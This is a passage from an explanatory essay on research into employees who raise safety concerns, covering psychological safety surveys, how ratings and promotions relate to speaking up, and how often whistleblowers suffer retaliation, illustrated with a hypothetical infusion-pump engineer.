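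How much other people speak up may matter too. In a 2019 study in the same review, teammates saw people who spoke up as more influential when the rest of the team rarely did. They also gave more influence to people who spoke up while the team was generating ideas than to those who waited until it was carrying them out. Safety reviewers are at a disadvantage on both counts if they object often and can only test a product after it is built.

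### Pay, promotion and leaving

There is much less evidence about pay and promotion. In *What do proactive people do?* (2001), Seibert, Kraimer and Crant followed 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years. They measured how proactive the employees were at the start, and later measured their innovation, their knowledge of office politics, how actively they managed their careers and how much they spoke up. Speaking up was associated with slower salary growth and fewer promotions, while the other three were associated with faster salary growth and more promotions.

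The order of events is unclear, so this result may not show that speaking up harms people's careers. Seibert and colleagues measured voice at the end of the two years and counted promotions received during those same two years. An employee who missed promotions might well have started to complain, and the data would look the same as if her managers had passed her over for complaining.

Nieberle and Fladerer cite a 2024 study that found no relationship between voice and career growth. But voice seems to help in hiring. In research from 2011, job applicants who mentioned times they had spoken up received higher evaluations and higher salary recommendations. Evaluators presumably find it easier to admire speaking up when they were not the manager involved. None of these studies follows people whose job is to object. The closest comparison for them may be research on the pay and rank of risk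 managers in banks.

According to the same review, people who speak up generally say they are less inclined to leave, though people who intend to stay may still leave. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) studied the connection between voice and departures in *When does voice lead to exit? It depends on leadership*. The answer in the title fits Hirschman's account of people choosing between speaking up and leaving, since speaking up is a reason to stay only if somebody with power responds. If engineers whose managers resent objections tend to leave, a study of ratings that surveys only current staff will mostly find objectors with tolerant managers, and objecting will look safer than it is.

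Other studies follow people who stay. Two longitudinal studies published in 2015 found that raising concerns left employees more drained, while making suggestions left them less drained, and that drained employees spoke up less afterwards. In a 2019 study, employees whose managers turned them down were encouraged to speak up again only if the managers explained the refusal sensitively. Newton and colleagues found in 2024 that when managers agreed but handed the extra work to the person who had raised the issue, that person became overloaded, regretted having spoken and spoke up less. For example, the pump manager might hold the release but tell the engineer to find the fault by herself over the weekend, and she would probably hesitate to report the next one.

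### Poor ratings before and after complaints

A link between complaints and poor ratings does not prove that managers punish people who complain. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, of whom 20 do poor work and get poor ratings for it. Half of those 20 complain, but only a fifth of the other 80 do. Then 10 of the 26 engineers who complain have poor ratings (38%), compared with 10 of the 74 who don't complain (14%), even though no manager has held a complaint against anyone.

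A company can also truthfully report that employees who raise objections get better ratings, even if it punishes some of them for objecting. Suppose instead that good engineers notice more faults, so half of the 80 good ones object but only a fifth of the 20 weak ones do. The weak ones get poor ratings as before, and managers also mark down four good engineers purely for objecting. Then 8 of the 44 objectors have poor ratings (18%), compared with 16 of the 56 who kept quiet (29%).

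In a 2015 study covered by Nieberle and Fladerer's review, employees who spoke up had more injuries at work if their managers were not open to suggestions. This was probably because dangerous work gave them more to complain about, or because managers ignored the complaints and left the danger in place. Researchers could settle some of these questions about cause and effect by measuring the same people several times, but most have not. Only four of the studies in the review used objective or third-party measures of the speaker's performance, and their results were mixed.

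In Burris's experiment, 45 readers judged an employee from written material and had no history with her. This avoids the problem that employees who complain may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the result gives some reason to think that challenging a manager lowers ratings by itself. However, the experiment was small, and the readers did not have to work with the employee.

Managers may also be reacting to how someone speaks. Li describes a 2012 study in which observers watched videos of employees speaking up and gave better evaluations to those who offered a solution, spoke early, and came across as expert and trustworthy. A 2013 study found that speaking up helped ratings more for people who were good at managing their emotions. So a manager who marks down the engineer may mind that she objected four days before the release, or that she sounded angry. The manager might have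 accepted the same facts in a calm message a month earlier, but the engineer did not have the test results then.

The advice on offering solutions conflicts. Offering one helped in the videos, but Burris and colleagues found in 2022 that managers respond less well to messages that mix concerns with suggestions than to messages that contain only one kind, because mixed messages take more effort to follow. Managers were more willing to act on a point when the employee phrased it as a question, and also when the employee stated the issue directly. An engineer could do both by asking, "Do we know why the pump kept running after the alarm in two runs?" A hospital's safety ideally would not depend on such phrasing, but the engineer has little to lose by trying it.

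### Problems that never happened

A manager who does not dislike objections may still fail to reward them, because a successful objection leaves little to see. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they had carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil to find out why so few programmes to improve how companies work produce lasting results.

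Repenning and Sterman describe what they call the capability trap. In their account, output depends on how many hours people work and on capability, or how much they get done in each hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. When output falls short, a manager can give people time for such work or press them to produce more. Pressure seems to work better at first, because people save time by skipping maintenance and output rises immediately. Machines and skills take a while to deteriorate, but when they do, output falls, the manager applies more pressure and people have even less time for maintenance.

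Managers in the trap tend to draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates what the pressure achieved by a factor of three. A supervisor at a car company said that if someone objected, telling team leaders that a fifth of their output was garbage and that they should stop the line, they would answer that they could not hit their numbers without "running like crazy".

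Companies that depend on last-minute rescues reward the people who carry them out. Those people are promoted, and as senior managers they favour others like themselves. One project leader explained their own career this way. Someone who prevents a crisis leaves no rescue for anyone to carry out, and so has none to cite when being considered for promotion.

Engineers adapt to this. In all the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely kept serious design problems to themselves for fear of retribution. At one, they called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would come out first. At another, the motto was never to reveal a problem until you had the solution. The motto makes sense if listeners prefer people who bring solutions, as they did in the videos. But the pump engineer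 does not yet know whether the fault is in the pump at all, so if she followed the motto she would keep quiet until after the release.

Repenning and Sterman developed their theory from two improvement programmes at one carmaker, and later saw the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied. For promotions, they rely on what engineers and managers told them, not on personnel records, so people who missed a promotion may exaggerate how well the heroes are rewarded. But a simple calculation shows that careful reviewers can look worse than careless ones even if everybody judges the record honestly.

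Suppose a company makes 20 releases, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure, and that delaying a release removes the risk. A reviewer who holds all 20 will have a record of 20 delays and no failures. A second reviewer, who passes all 20, has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of having no delays and no failures, which is a better record than the first reviewer's in every respect the company can see. At five releases a year, the second reviewer has a 77% chance of a first year without failures, so his first appraisal will probably go well.

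Holding everything was not necessarily right. The first reviewer caused 20 delays and prevented one failure on average, since 20 times 5% is one. That is worthwhile only if a serious failure does more harm than 20 delays, which might be true for an infusion pump but probably not for an app that shows the canteen menu. Her record does not help the manager decide, because it lists only the delays.

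A good reviewer would hold only the risky releases. Suppose four of the 20 releases each have a 21% chance of failure and the other 16 each have a 1% chance, so the expected number of failures is still one.

| Reviewer | Delays | Chance of no serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Holds all 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Holds the four risky releases | 4 | 85% |
| Holds four releases at random | 4 | 42% |
| Passes all 20 | 0 | 33% |

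The skilled reviewer does far better than the one who picks at random, but their records are identical if nothing fails. After 20 releases without a failure, a manager who initially thought the reviewer was equally likely to be skilled or picking at random should put the odds that she is skilled at about two to one. This is weak evidence, even for a manager free of outcome bias.

The manager could learn more from the reviewer's reasons for each hold and from what the delay uncovered. If the pump engineer spends her two weeks tracing the fault to a line of code that ignores the alarm, other people can see what she prevented. Her decision to ask was just as good if the fault turns out to be a loose cable in the test rig, but the record then contains only a two-week delay and a working pump.

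## Surveys of silence and psychological safety

Ratings and promotion records can show what happened to people who spoke up, but they don't record when an engineer sees the pump keep running after an alarm and never mentions it. Researchers can ask her about it in confidence, or look for the faults and check who had reported them. Amy Edmondson began studying the subject using the second method, more or less by accident.

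### Error reports from eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Edmondson joined a Harvard team counting medication errors in two teaching hospitals. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors, as she describes in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited eight units every day and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 staff, of whom 159 replied. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors, and the correlation was strong (0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Differences in how sick the patients were did not explain the correlation.

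Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and its staff report 90% of them, while another makes 30 and its staff report 30%. The records will show 18 errors in the first unit and 9 in the second, so the unit that made more errors will appear to have made half as many.

Some details support this reading. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

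The study covered only eight units, though, and the survey questions that asked directly about reporting mistakes had weaker, non-significant correlations with the error rates. Edmondson also accepts that nobody could separate the errors people made from those that came to light, so the study doesn't show which unit was safest for patients. It does give companies good reason not to reward the team with the fewest reported problems.

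The differences were between wards of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson attributes them largely to the leaders of each small work group, not to the culture of the hospital as a whole. A company-wide survey that finds staff fairly comfortable speaking up could therefore be averaging one team that reports everything with another that reports nothing.

### How a team gets its score

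For her 1999 study, Edmondson went to a maker of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. There, 427 members of 51 teams, from chair production to new product development, rated seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Some of the statements describe an unsafe team, so she reversed those answers by subtracting them from 8. The pump engineer might answer four of the seven like this:

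| Statement | Her answer | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues." | 3 | 3 |
| "It is safe to take a risk on this team." | 2 | 2 |
| "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." | 6 | 2 |
| "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help." | 5 | 3 |

Her average on these is 2.5. The team's score is the average of its members' scores, so if her five colleagues average 5.8, the team gets 5.25, which is also the average for the furniture company's teams. Someone who saw only the team score couldn't tell that one member, perhaps the only one who tests alarms, was afraid to speak.

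Averaging team-mates' answers makes sense only if they tend to agree. Edmondson checked this with the intraclass correlation, which measures the share of variation in answers that lies between teams. It was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for how motivated people felt by their work. Psychological safety therefore seems to be a characteristic of teams in a way that motivation is not, but more than half of the variation in psychological safety was still among people on the same team.

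Teams that scored higher on psychological safety did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. They also got higher performance ratings from the managers who received their work. Once she took learning behaviour into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance. This would fit if feeling safe helps only when it leads people to look for problems and talk about them.

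Only one of the seven statements is directly about raising problems. The others cover things like whether members reject people for being different or undermine one another. A high score is therefore evidence of a decent atmosphere, but only indirect evidence that people would object to a release. An engineer at a pump company might also misread the statement about risk. Edmondson meant the risk of looking foolish or difficult, but the engineer might take it to mean shipping untested software.

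### What people keep to themselves

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees, mostly office workers. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to the people above them, and 23% said they definitely were not.

The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to take part. The 85% is also a share of people, not of concerns, so someone who withheld one concern out of fifty-one counts the same as someone who withheld all of them.

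They most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%). Another common category, at 35%, was problems with how the organisation worked and ideas for improving it, which would include most safety objections. A fifth mentioned ethics or fairness. People could give several reasons for their silence. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would make no difference, 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. One research engineer, who was worried about promotion, said that "employees who are rewarded are the ones who go along with the plan".

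Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labelled a troublemaker could do an employee lasting harm. Her coworkers may see even her ordinary questions as troublemaking, leave her out of discussions and help her less, so that her work gets harder and eventually worse. Her manager can then give her an honest poor rating without having decided to punish her. Milliken and colleagues present this as speculation based on what their interviewees expected, and did not follow anyone to see whether it happened.

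Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues were frustrated with a system that did not work properly. Other researchers have found a similar reluctance to report bad news on software projects. People also kept quiet because of how others had been treated. One woman in financial services did not raise her issue because she knew that a colleague had already done so and that the boss had answered, "you got what you deserved". A manager who responds harshly to one engineer may therefore silence several others who did not witness the exchange.

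### Unspoken rules

Some people keep quiet without being conscious of any fear. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, in four studies that began with interviews at a large company. HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* reports that the interviews were with more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech firm, who held back ideas for improving their work as well as bad news. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the conclusion that speaking up may seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place".

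Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs, and Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* lists them with examples. All five could apply to the pump engineer in the same week.

| Unspoken rule | Why the pump engineer might keep quiet |
|---|---|
| People who created a plan take offence when others want to change it. | Her manager chose the release date. |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak. | She has two unexplained failures and no repair. |
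| Do not raise problems with your boss in front of more senior people. | The director will be at the release meeting. |
| Do not embarrass the boss in public by speaking without warning. | The manager is travelling and she cannot reach him first. |
| Speaking up is bad for your career. | Appraisals are next month. |

The rules are partly true. Managers do react worse to concerns that employees raise in public, and the engineers who never revealed a problem without a solution had learned that rule from experience. But people who take a rule for granted will apply it to every boss, including one who would rather hear about a problem. That boss may sincerely invite concerns and not understand why nobody raises them.

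These beliefs also make psychological safety harder to measure. An engineer who thinks it is bad manners to question her manager in front of the director may not feel that the team is unsafe, so she may rate it highly in a survey and still say nothing when she has an objection.

### Feeling safe and still not objecting

An engineer either raises a particular concern or stays silent about it, but over a year the same engineer can do a lot of both. A developer who notices ten faults might report six and hide four, while a colleague notices two and reports both. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so you can tell very little about how much someone is keeping back from how much they speak up.

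Sherf and colleagues argue that people speak up to achieve something and keep quiet to avoid being harmed. This applies to warnings as well as suggestions, because someone who warns others takes a risk to protect the group. Speaking up should therefore depend mainly on whether people think it will change anything, and silence mainly on whether they feel safe.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* pooled 162 papers. According to a summary, the belief that speaking up has an impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, compared with 28% for psychological safety. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and expected impact for 11%. Much of the variation in both behaviours remained unexplained. A second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern from month to month. People's beliefs predicted their later voice and silence, but their voice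 and silence did not predict their later beliefs.

A team can feel safe and still raise few objections. Suppose the manager of a pump team is kind and has never punished anyone for raising a problem. He also lets the sales department set the release dates, and in three years no objection has changed one. His engineers could honestly give the team a high score for psychological safety and still see no point in asking for two more weeks. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in employees' silence.

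If this manager hears few objections and promises that nobody will get into trouble for raising them, he is addressing a fear his team does not have. He would probably do better to act on an objection and tell everyone what changed. In a team that has influence but is afraid to speak up, protection from punishment or an anonymous channel makes more sense, if people trust the channel. Staff at AI developers do not always trust theirs.

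The interviews fit this only partly. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave futility as a reason for keeping quiet, which seems a lot if expected impact has so little to do with silence. Perhaps people who have given up on being heard stop thinking of their concerns as things they are withholding, so they do not report them as silence on a questionnaire but remember them when an interviewer asks.

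Keeping quiet may also contribute to burnout. Sherf and colleagues found that silence accounted for 92% of the variation in burnout that silence and speaking up together explained. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a later review of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, also found more burnout among people who kept quiet more and spoke up less. But burnout could instead cause silence, because exhausted people may lack the energy to raise concerns. Other studies found that raising concerns drains people too, so an engineer with a serious worry may be worn down whether or not they speak up.

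### Google's study of its own teams

Psychological safety became widely known outside universities through Project Aristotle, Google's two-year study of what made its teams succeed. The New York Times reported that feeling secure enough to contribute was by far the most common feature of the high-performing teams. University at Buffalo's *How 'psychological safety' helps high-performing teams stand out* (2021) cites the study and decades of other research as evidence that psychological safety may matter more than members' experience, education or IQ.

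Psychological safety could be very common among good teams and still be nearly useless for telling them apart from bad ones, as it would be if 90% of the best teams and 88% of the worst felt safe. Even a large gap would not show whether safety or success came first, because people on a successful team have fewer failures to blame one another for.

The result also concerns performance, which can be separate from how a team treats safety objections. If the pump ships on time and the fault happens to injure no one, the team may well count as high-performing. To learn about objections, a company would have to ask its teams what concerns people had raised or withheld, and what happened next.

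### One person, two answers

In many of these surveys, the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. An engineer who has just received a bonus may say that her team is psychologically safe and that it learns from its mistakes, while one who has just quarrelled with a colleague may deny both. The two answers will correlate even if neither safety nor learning affects the other.

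Edmondson also asked managers outside the teams to rate how well the teams learned. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour between teams when members rated both, and 35% when the outside managers rated learning. A good part of the original figure may therefore have come from using the same respondents for both measures, but 35% is still substantial for a study of this kind.

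The outsiders' ratings had a similar problem. Their ratings of a team's learning and of its performance correlated at 0.81, which suggests that they formed one general opinion of each team and used it for both ratings. Edmondson saw this and avoided testing the two against each other. A company could check its own surveys more simply by taking the psychological safety score from half of a team's members and the account of how the team handles problems from the other half. That would remove the effect of one person's mood, but not of a mood that the whole team shares.

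Self-report is harder to avoid when studying silence, because often only the person who withheld a concern knows that it existed. The most frightened people may also be the least willing to admit that they kept quiet. At the furniture company, employees generally sealed their answers in envelopes, which company staff collected and posted to Edmondson. Employees who distrusted the company might have doubted that their answers would stay private.

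Her survey also covered only one company at one point in time. She warned that it could not establish causes, and that psychological safety and speaking up may reinforce each other as people take small risks and see what happens. The six-month study by Sherf and colleagues partly addresses this because it measured beliefs before behaviour, but it still relied on self-reports.

### Can a team feel too safe?

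*The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports five studies of performance on routine duties, including one of nurses. Performance was better at moderate levels of psychological safety than at low levels, but declined at high levels. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli explains that a nurse giving medicine should follow the protocol every time rather than try out a new method.

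Psych Safety, a website that promotes psychological safety at work, objects strongly to *The Limits of Psychological Safety*. Its review disputes that nursing is routine work and argues that the declines are very small, rest on few data points and conflict with the researchers' own statistical models. *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, on the same site, adds that the researchers confuse psychological safety with low standards and avoiding conflict. The site has an obvious interest in defending psychological safety, but its statistical objection still deserves attention.

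Researchers usually test for a curve by adding the square of the safety score to their equation. Suppose they find that performance equals 40 + 13S − S², where S is the team's score out of 7. Performance is 80 at a score of 5, peaks at 82.25 at 6.5, and falls to 82 at 7. The loss from "too much" safety is at most a quarter of a point and affects only teams scoring above 6.5, so a manager whose team scores 4 would have no good reason to worry about it.

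Still, the general idea is plausible. Edmondson wrote in 1999 that seeking feedback and experimenting take time, and may reduce efficiency when the work is highly routine. There is also evidence from more than 170,000 survey responses, collected over three years from teachers at 545 New York City public schools. According to Psych Safety's summary of *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet federal performance targets, while schools whose staff felt more accountable were more likely to. Schools with relatively low safety and high accountability had the best results over time, although even the "low" schools were not low in absolute terms. The researchers' explanation is that without accountability, people may speak freely about things that do not help the work.

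Eldor and colleagues likewise found that collective accountability can offset the decline. How it affects a safety objection depends greatly on what the team is accountable for. If the pump team has to answer for the release date, two weeks spent investigating a loose alarm will count as poor performance, whatever the investigation finds. Its members would have a reason to want those two weeks if they had to answer for alarms that fail in hospitals.

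## Surveys and records of what happens to whistleblowers

Suppose the pump company ships the update and leaves the two failed runs out of the file it sends to the regulator. If the engineer reports this, she becomes a whistleblower, and her employer may punish her. Published estimates of the share of whistleblowers who suffer retaliation run from about 1% to more than 90%. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, asked whether it is a myth that most do. The answer depends heavily on whom researchers count and what they count as retaliation. Hersh (2002), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, points out that whistleblowing itself has no universally agreed definition.

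### Four rates from one survey

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of American federal employees from 1992 and 2010. About 42,000 people answered the 2010 survey, 58% of those the board approached. Of these, 11.1% had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. About 65% of that group told someone, counting those who told only a friend or colleague, and 42.5% of those who made a report said others had identified them as its source. About 400 people said management had taken or threatened a reprisal against them.

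Very different rates can be calculated from those 400 people. The group sizes below are calculated from the board's percentages and are rough because the board weighted its results.

| Group | People, roughly | Share reporting a reprisal or threat |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 42,000 | 1% |
| Saw wrongdoing | 4,700 | 9% |
| Told someone | 3,000 | 13% |
| Became known as the source | 1,300 | About a third |

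The bottom row is the relevant one for the pump engineer if she plans to sign her report. The top row is low mainly because most people had nothing to report. The board's exact figure for the bottom row was 36.2%, almost the same as in 1992. But when asked a more detailed question, only 21.6% of the people in that row said they had suffered an actual reprisal, while 44% said nothing had happened to them and 7.1% said management had given them credit for reporting the problem.

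The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1% of federal employees in 2010 had experienced or observed retaliation for whistleblowing in their work unit. That is about eight times the 1% in the table, partly because the question covered two years and included witnesses. If a manager punishes one person in a unit of eight and everyone notices, all eight can truthfully answer yes. The figure rose to 14.3% in 2016 and fell to 6.5% in 2021, but the Board said in a 2025 notice that it had revised the 2021 data and would not update the report.

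The board sampled only current employees, so the survey misses most people who lost their jobs and understates the worst outcomes. Even so, 8.9% of those who described a reprisal in 2010 said their agency had fired them. They must have got their jobs back or found new ones in government. The survey may overstate milder reprisals, because an employee can mistake an honest poor rating for revenge.

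### Half of those who report

Private-sector figures are higher. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. The Initiative's 2024 report on the United States, based on a survey of 2,845 employees of for-profit companies, puts the rate at 49%.

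Out of 1,000 American employees in that survey, about 460 had seen misconduct, 294 had reported it and 144 (14%) had experienced retaliation. The rate among federal staff was 1%. Company managers may well be more vindictive, but the survey also defined misconduct and retaliation more broadly. Misconduct included breaches of internet policy and favouritism in hiring, and the most common form of retaliation was being ignored by other employees. The federal question covered only reprisals by management. An engineer might correct a safety file if it meant being ignored by colleagues, but not if it meant losing her job, so a rate that combines the two will not help her decide.

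The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's figures also change with the wording of its questions. Its 2024 report gives the American retaliation rate for 2020 as 66%, but its 2021 report gave 79%. The 2021 report based its figure on a general question about misconduct, while the 2024 report probably used questions about specific kinds. The 2021 report also said that retaliation had nearly doubled since 2017, when the rate was 44%. In 2017, however, people could answer only yes or no. In 2020 they could choose "after every report", "after some of the reports" or "never", and the Initiative counted the first two as yes. Someone who had reported four problems and faced retaliation for one of them might have said no in 2017 and "some" in 2020.

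A few of the 2020 results are hard to take literally. Among people who had reported misconduct, 92% of top managers said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 45% of employees who managed nobody. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, board members were also more likely than employees to have faced or witnessed retaliation (four in ten, against 16%). Senior people may report more often, and about more powerful colleagues. Careless answers could also contribute. Suppose 200 attentive people have reported misconduct and 50 of them (25%) suffered retaliation. If another 50 people on an online panel click yes to everything, the rate becomes 100 out of 250, or 40%. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened here, but it could happen in any survey that narrows its sample with a series of yes-or-no questions.

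### People already known as whistleblowers

*Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation*, a 1999 paper by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, draws on interviews and questionnaires with whistleblowers across the United States and with people who had seen wrongdoing but kept silent. Workforce surveys tend to miss such people. About two-thirds of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, and similar shares described poor appraisals and blacklisting. Whistleblowers and silent observers had similar personal backgrounds, and no method of disclosure reliably protected whistleblowers. Retaliation was most severe when the misconduct was part of how the organisation normally made its money.

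As with the collections of cases described earlier, researchers are much more likely to hear of a whistleblower if the report led to a dispute. Suppose 1,000 people report something and employers dismiss 30 of them. If a researcher hears of 20 of those dismissed and 10 of the other 970, 67% of the sample will have lost their jobs, although the true rate is 3%.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They found the cases through shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and used press coverage to work out who first brought each one to light. Employees were first in 27 cases and stayed anonymous in 10 of them. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the employee lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

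Some of the cases fit their classification poorly. One of the 14 was a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month prison sentence for his own part in the fraud. Another was a new chief executive who resigned soon after forcing his company to disclose its problems, and was running a different company within a year. The finance chief of JDN Realty is counted among the three who escaped, although he brought a wrongful dismissal suit and received $2.3 million. With only 17 cases, reclassifying one person changes the rate by six percentage points.

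Dyck and colleagues argue that their figures understate how much whistleblowing harms the people who do it, because those who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet or stayed anonymous. But their sample also excludes every problem that managers fixed when an employee mentioned it, because those problems don't lead to shareholder lawsuits. This biases the figures in the other direction, and the effect is probably larger for an engineer deciding whether to tell her manager about a missing test result.

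They also looked at outsiders whose job is to examine companies. Half of the 16 companies whose auditors exposed a fraud replaced those auditors, compared with about 15% of all the companies where someone other than management exposed it. Of 17 journalists who broke such a story, none had a lower-ranking job a year later and three had a higher-ranking one. The company under examination pays the auditor but not the journalist. A safety reviewer is also paid by the organisation under review and, unlike an auditor, has no other clients.

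### Who reports and who suffers for it

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. It found that the threat of retaliation was related to intentions to report but not to actual reporting. In general, features of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had. Retaliation depended more on the situation than on who the whistleblower was. To the researchers' surprise, people said they were more willing to report someone close to them. Perhaps they imagined speaking privately to a friend, which is easier than reporting a stranger to the authorities.

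Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, based on the company's assessments of workplace culture, says that more than 85% of employees would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who witness it do. In the Initiative's survey, the reporting rate at American companies in 2023 was higher, at 64%. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, found that fear of the consequences would stop 33% from reporting. That figure measures fear of retaliation rather than how often it happens, and Outten & Golden has an interest in the subject because it is a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

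People may also misjudge what would lead them to report. In the 2010 federal survey, 97% said that a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report, and only 16% said the same of a cash award. But money seemed to matter a good deal when Dyck and colleagues looked at what employees had done. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can keep 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, which makes rewards much more likely in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of frauds elsewhere. Because the reward is for exposing fraud, an engineer who prevents an injury by delaying a release would usually get nothing.

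In *Whistle-Blowers Face Retaliation*, Marcia Miceli describes a study in which about 8% of respondents said they had experienced retaliation. Retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, and when the wrongdoing harmed the public. Both could be true of the pump. Managers also seemed more likely to punish people who had reported anonymously, because they saw them as disloyal or cowardly. Anonymity protects an engineer while it lasts, but it may make punishment more likely if her manager works out who wrote the letter, which he will soon do if she is the only person who tests alarms.

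### From the first report to leaving

Whistleblowers often describe a similar series of events. They tell a supervisor, nothing changes, and they go to someone more senior. Colleagues start to avoid them, their performance ratings fall, and eventually they leave. The surveys support parts of this sequence, although they questioned people only once and did not follow them over time.

People who report wrongdoing usually start with their own managers. Of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 2010, 33.4% told their immediate supervisor and 19.9% told a higher-level supervisor. Only 5.1% went to their agency's inspector general, and 0.6% to the news media.

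Employees who take a concern beyond their supervisor seem more likely to face retaliation. According to an article published by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2013), 17% of employees who reported first to their supervisor said they had experienced retaliation, compared with 27% of those who went to upper management and 40% of those who used a company hotline. People with hostile supervisors have more reason to use a hotline, so these figures don't prove that using one makes retaliation more likely.

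Suppose 60 of 100 whistleblowers have fair supervisors and 40 have hostile ones, and that 10% of the first group and 50% of the second suffer retaliation whether they report to their supervisor or to a hotline. If 50 people with fair supervisors and 10 with hostile ones report to their supervisor, 10 of those 60 (17%) suffer retaliation. The remaining 10 with fair supervisors and 30 with hostile ones use the hotline, and 16 of those 40 (40%) suffer retaliation. These rates match the published ones for the two routes, even though the choice of route has no effect on retaliation in this example.

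The Ethics & Compliance Initiative likewise says that retaliation is more likely the more places an employee reports a concern to. It recommends acting quickly on the first report so that the employee doesn't need to make another. That would help if escalation provokes managers, and it would be good advice even if it doesn't.

Retaliation often starts soon after someone reports a concern. The Initiative's earlier research found that the first acts come within three weeks, and that others generally follow over the next 12 months or longer. If a company waits until the annual appraisal to check on the pump engineer, it could miss when colleagues stop inviting her to design meetings, and by then she may also have less good work to show.

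The federal data suggest that such exclusion is common. Of the roughly 400 people who described a reprisal or a threat in 2010, 63.5% said coworkers or managers had shunned them, 54.3% described verbal harassment or intimidation, 50.3% a poor appraisal and 38.9% a denied promotion. In response, 37.6% complained to a higher level of management and 26.4% did nothing. Complaining can weaken the engineer's position, because a complaint about her own rating is easier to dismiss as self-interest than her first report, which was about patients.

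Whistleblowers can still face trouble after they leave their jobs. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. His lawsuit eventually brought a reward of $70 million. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, received no such reward. He couldn't find another job and left his home town after threats and a break-in.

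### The employer's reason

The pump engineer needs evidence to go over her manager's head, and the evidence belongs to her employer. If she sends the test log to someone outside the company, the company may dismiss her for breaching confidentiality. She will say that she was dismissed for reporting the missing test runs. She may have broken the rule, and it may also be true that nobody would have cared about the breach if she had kept quiet about the pump.

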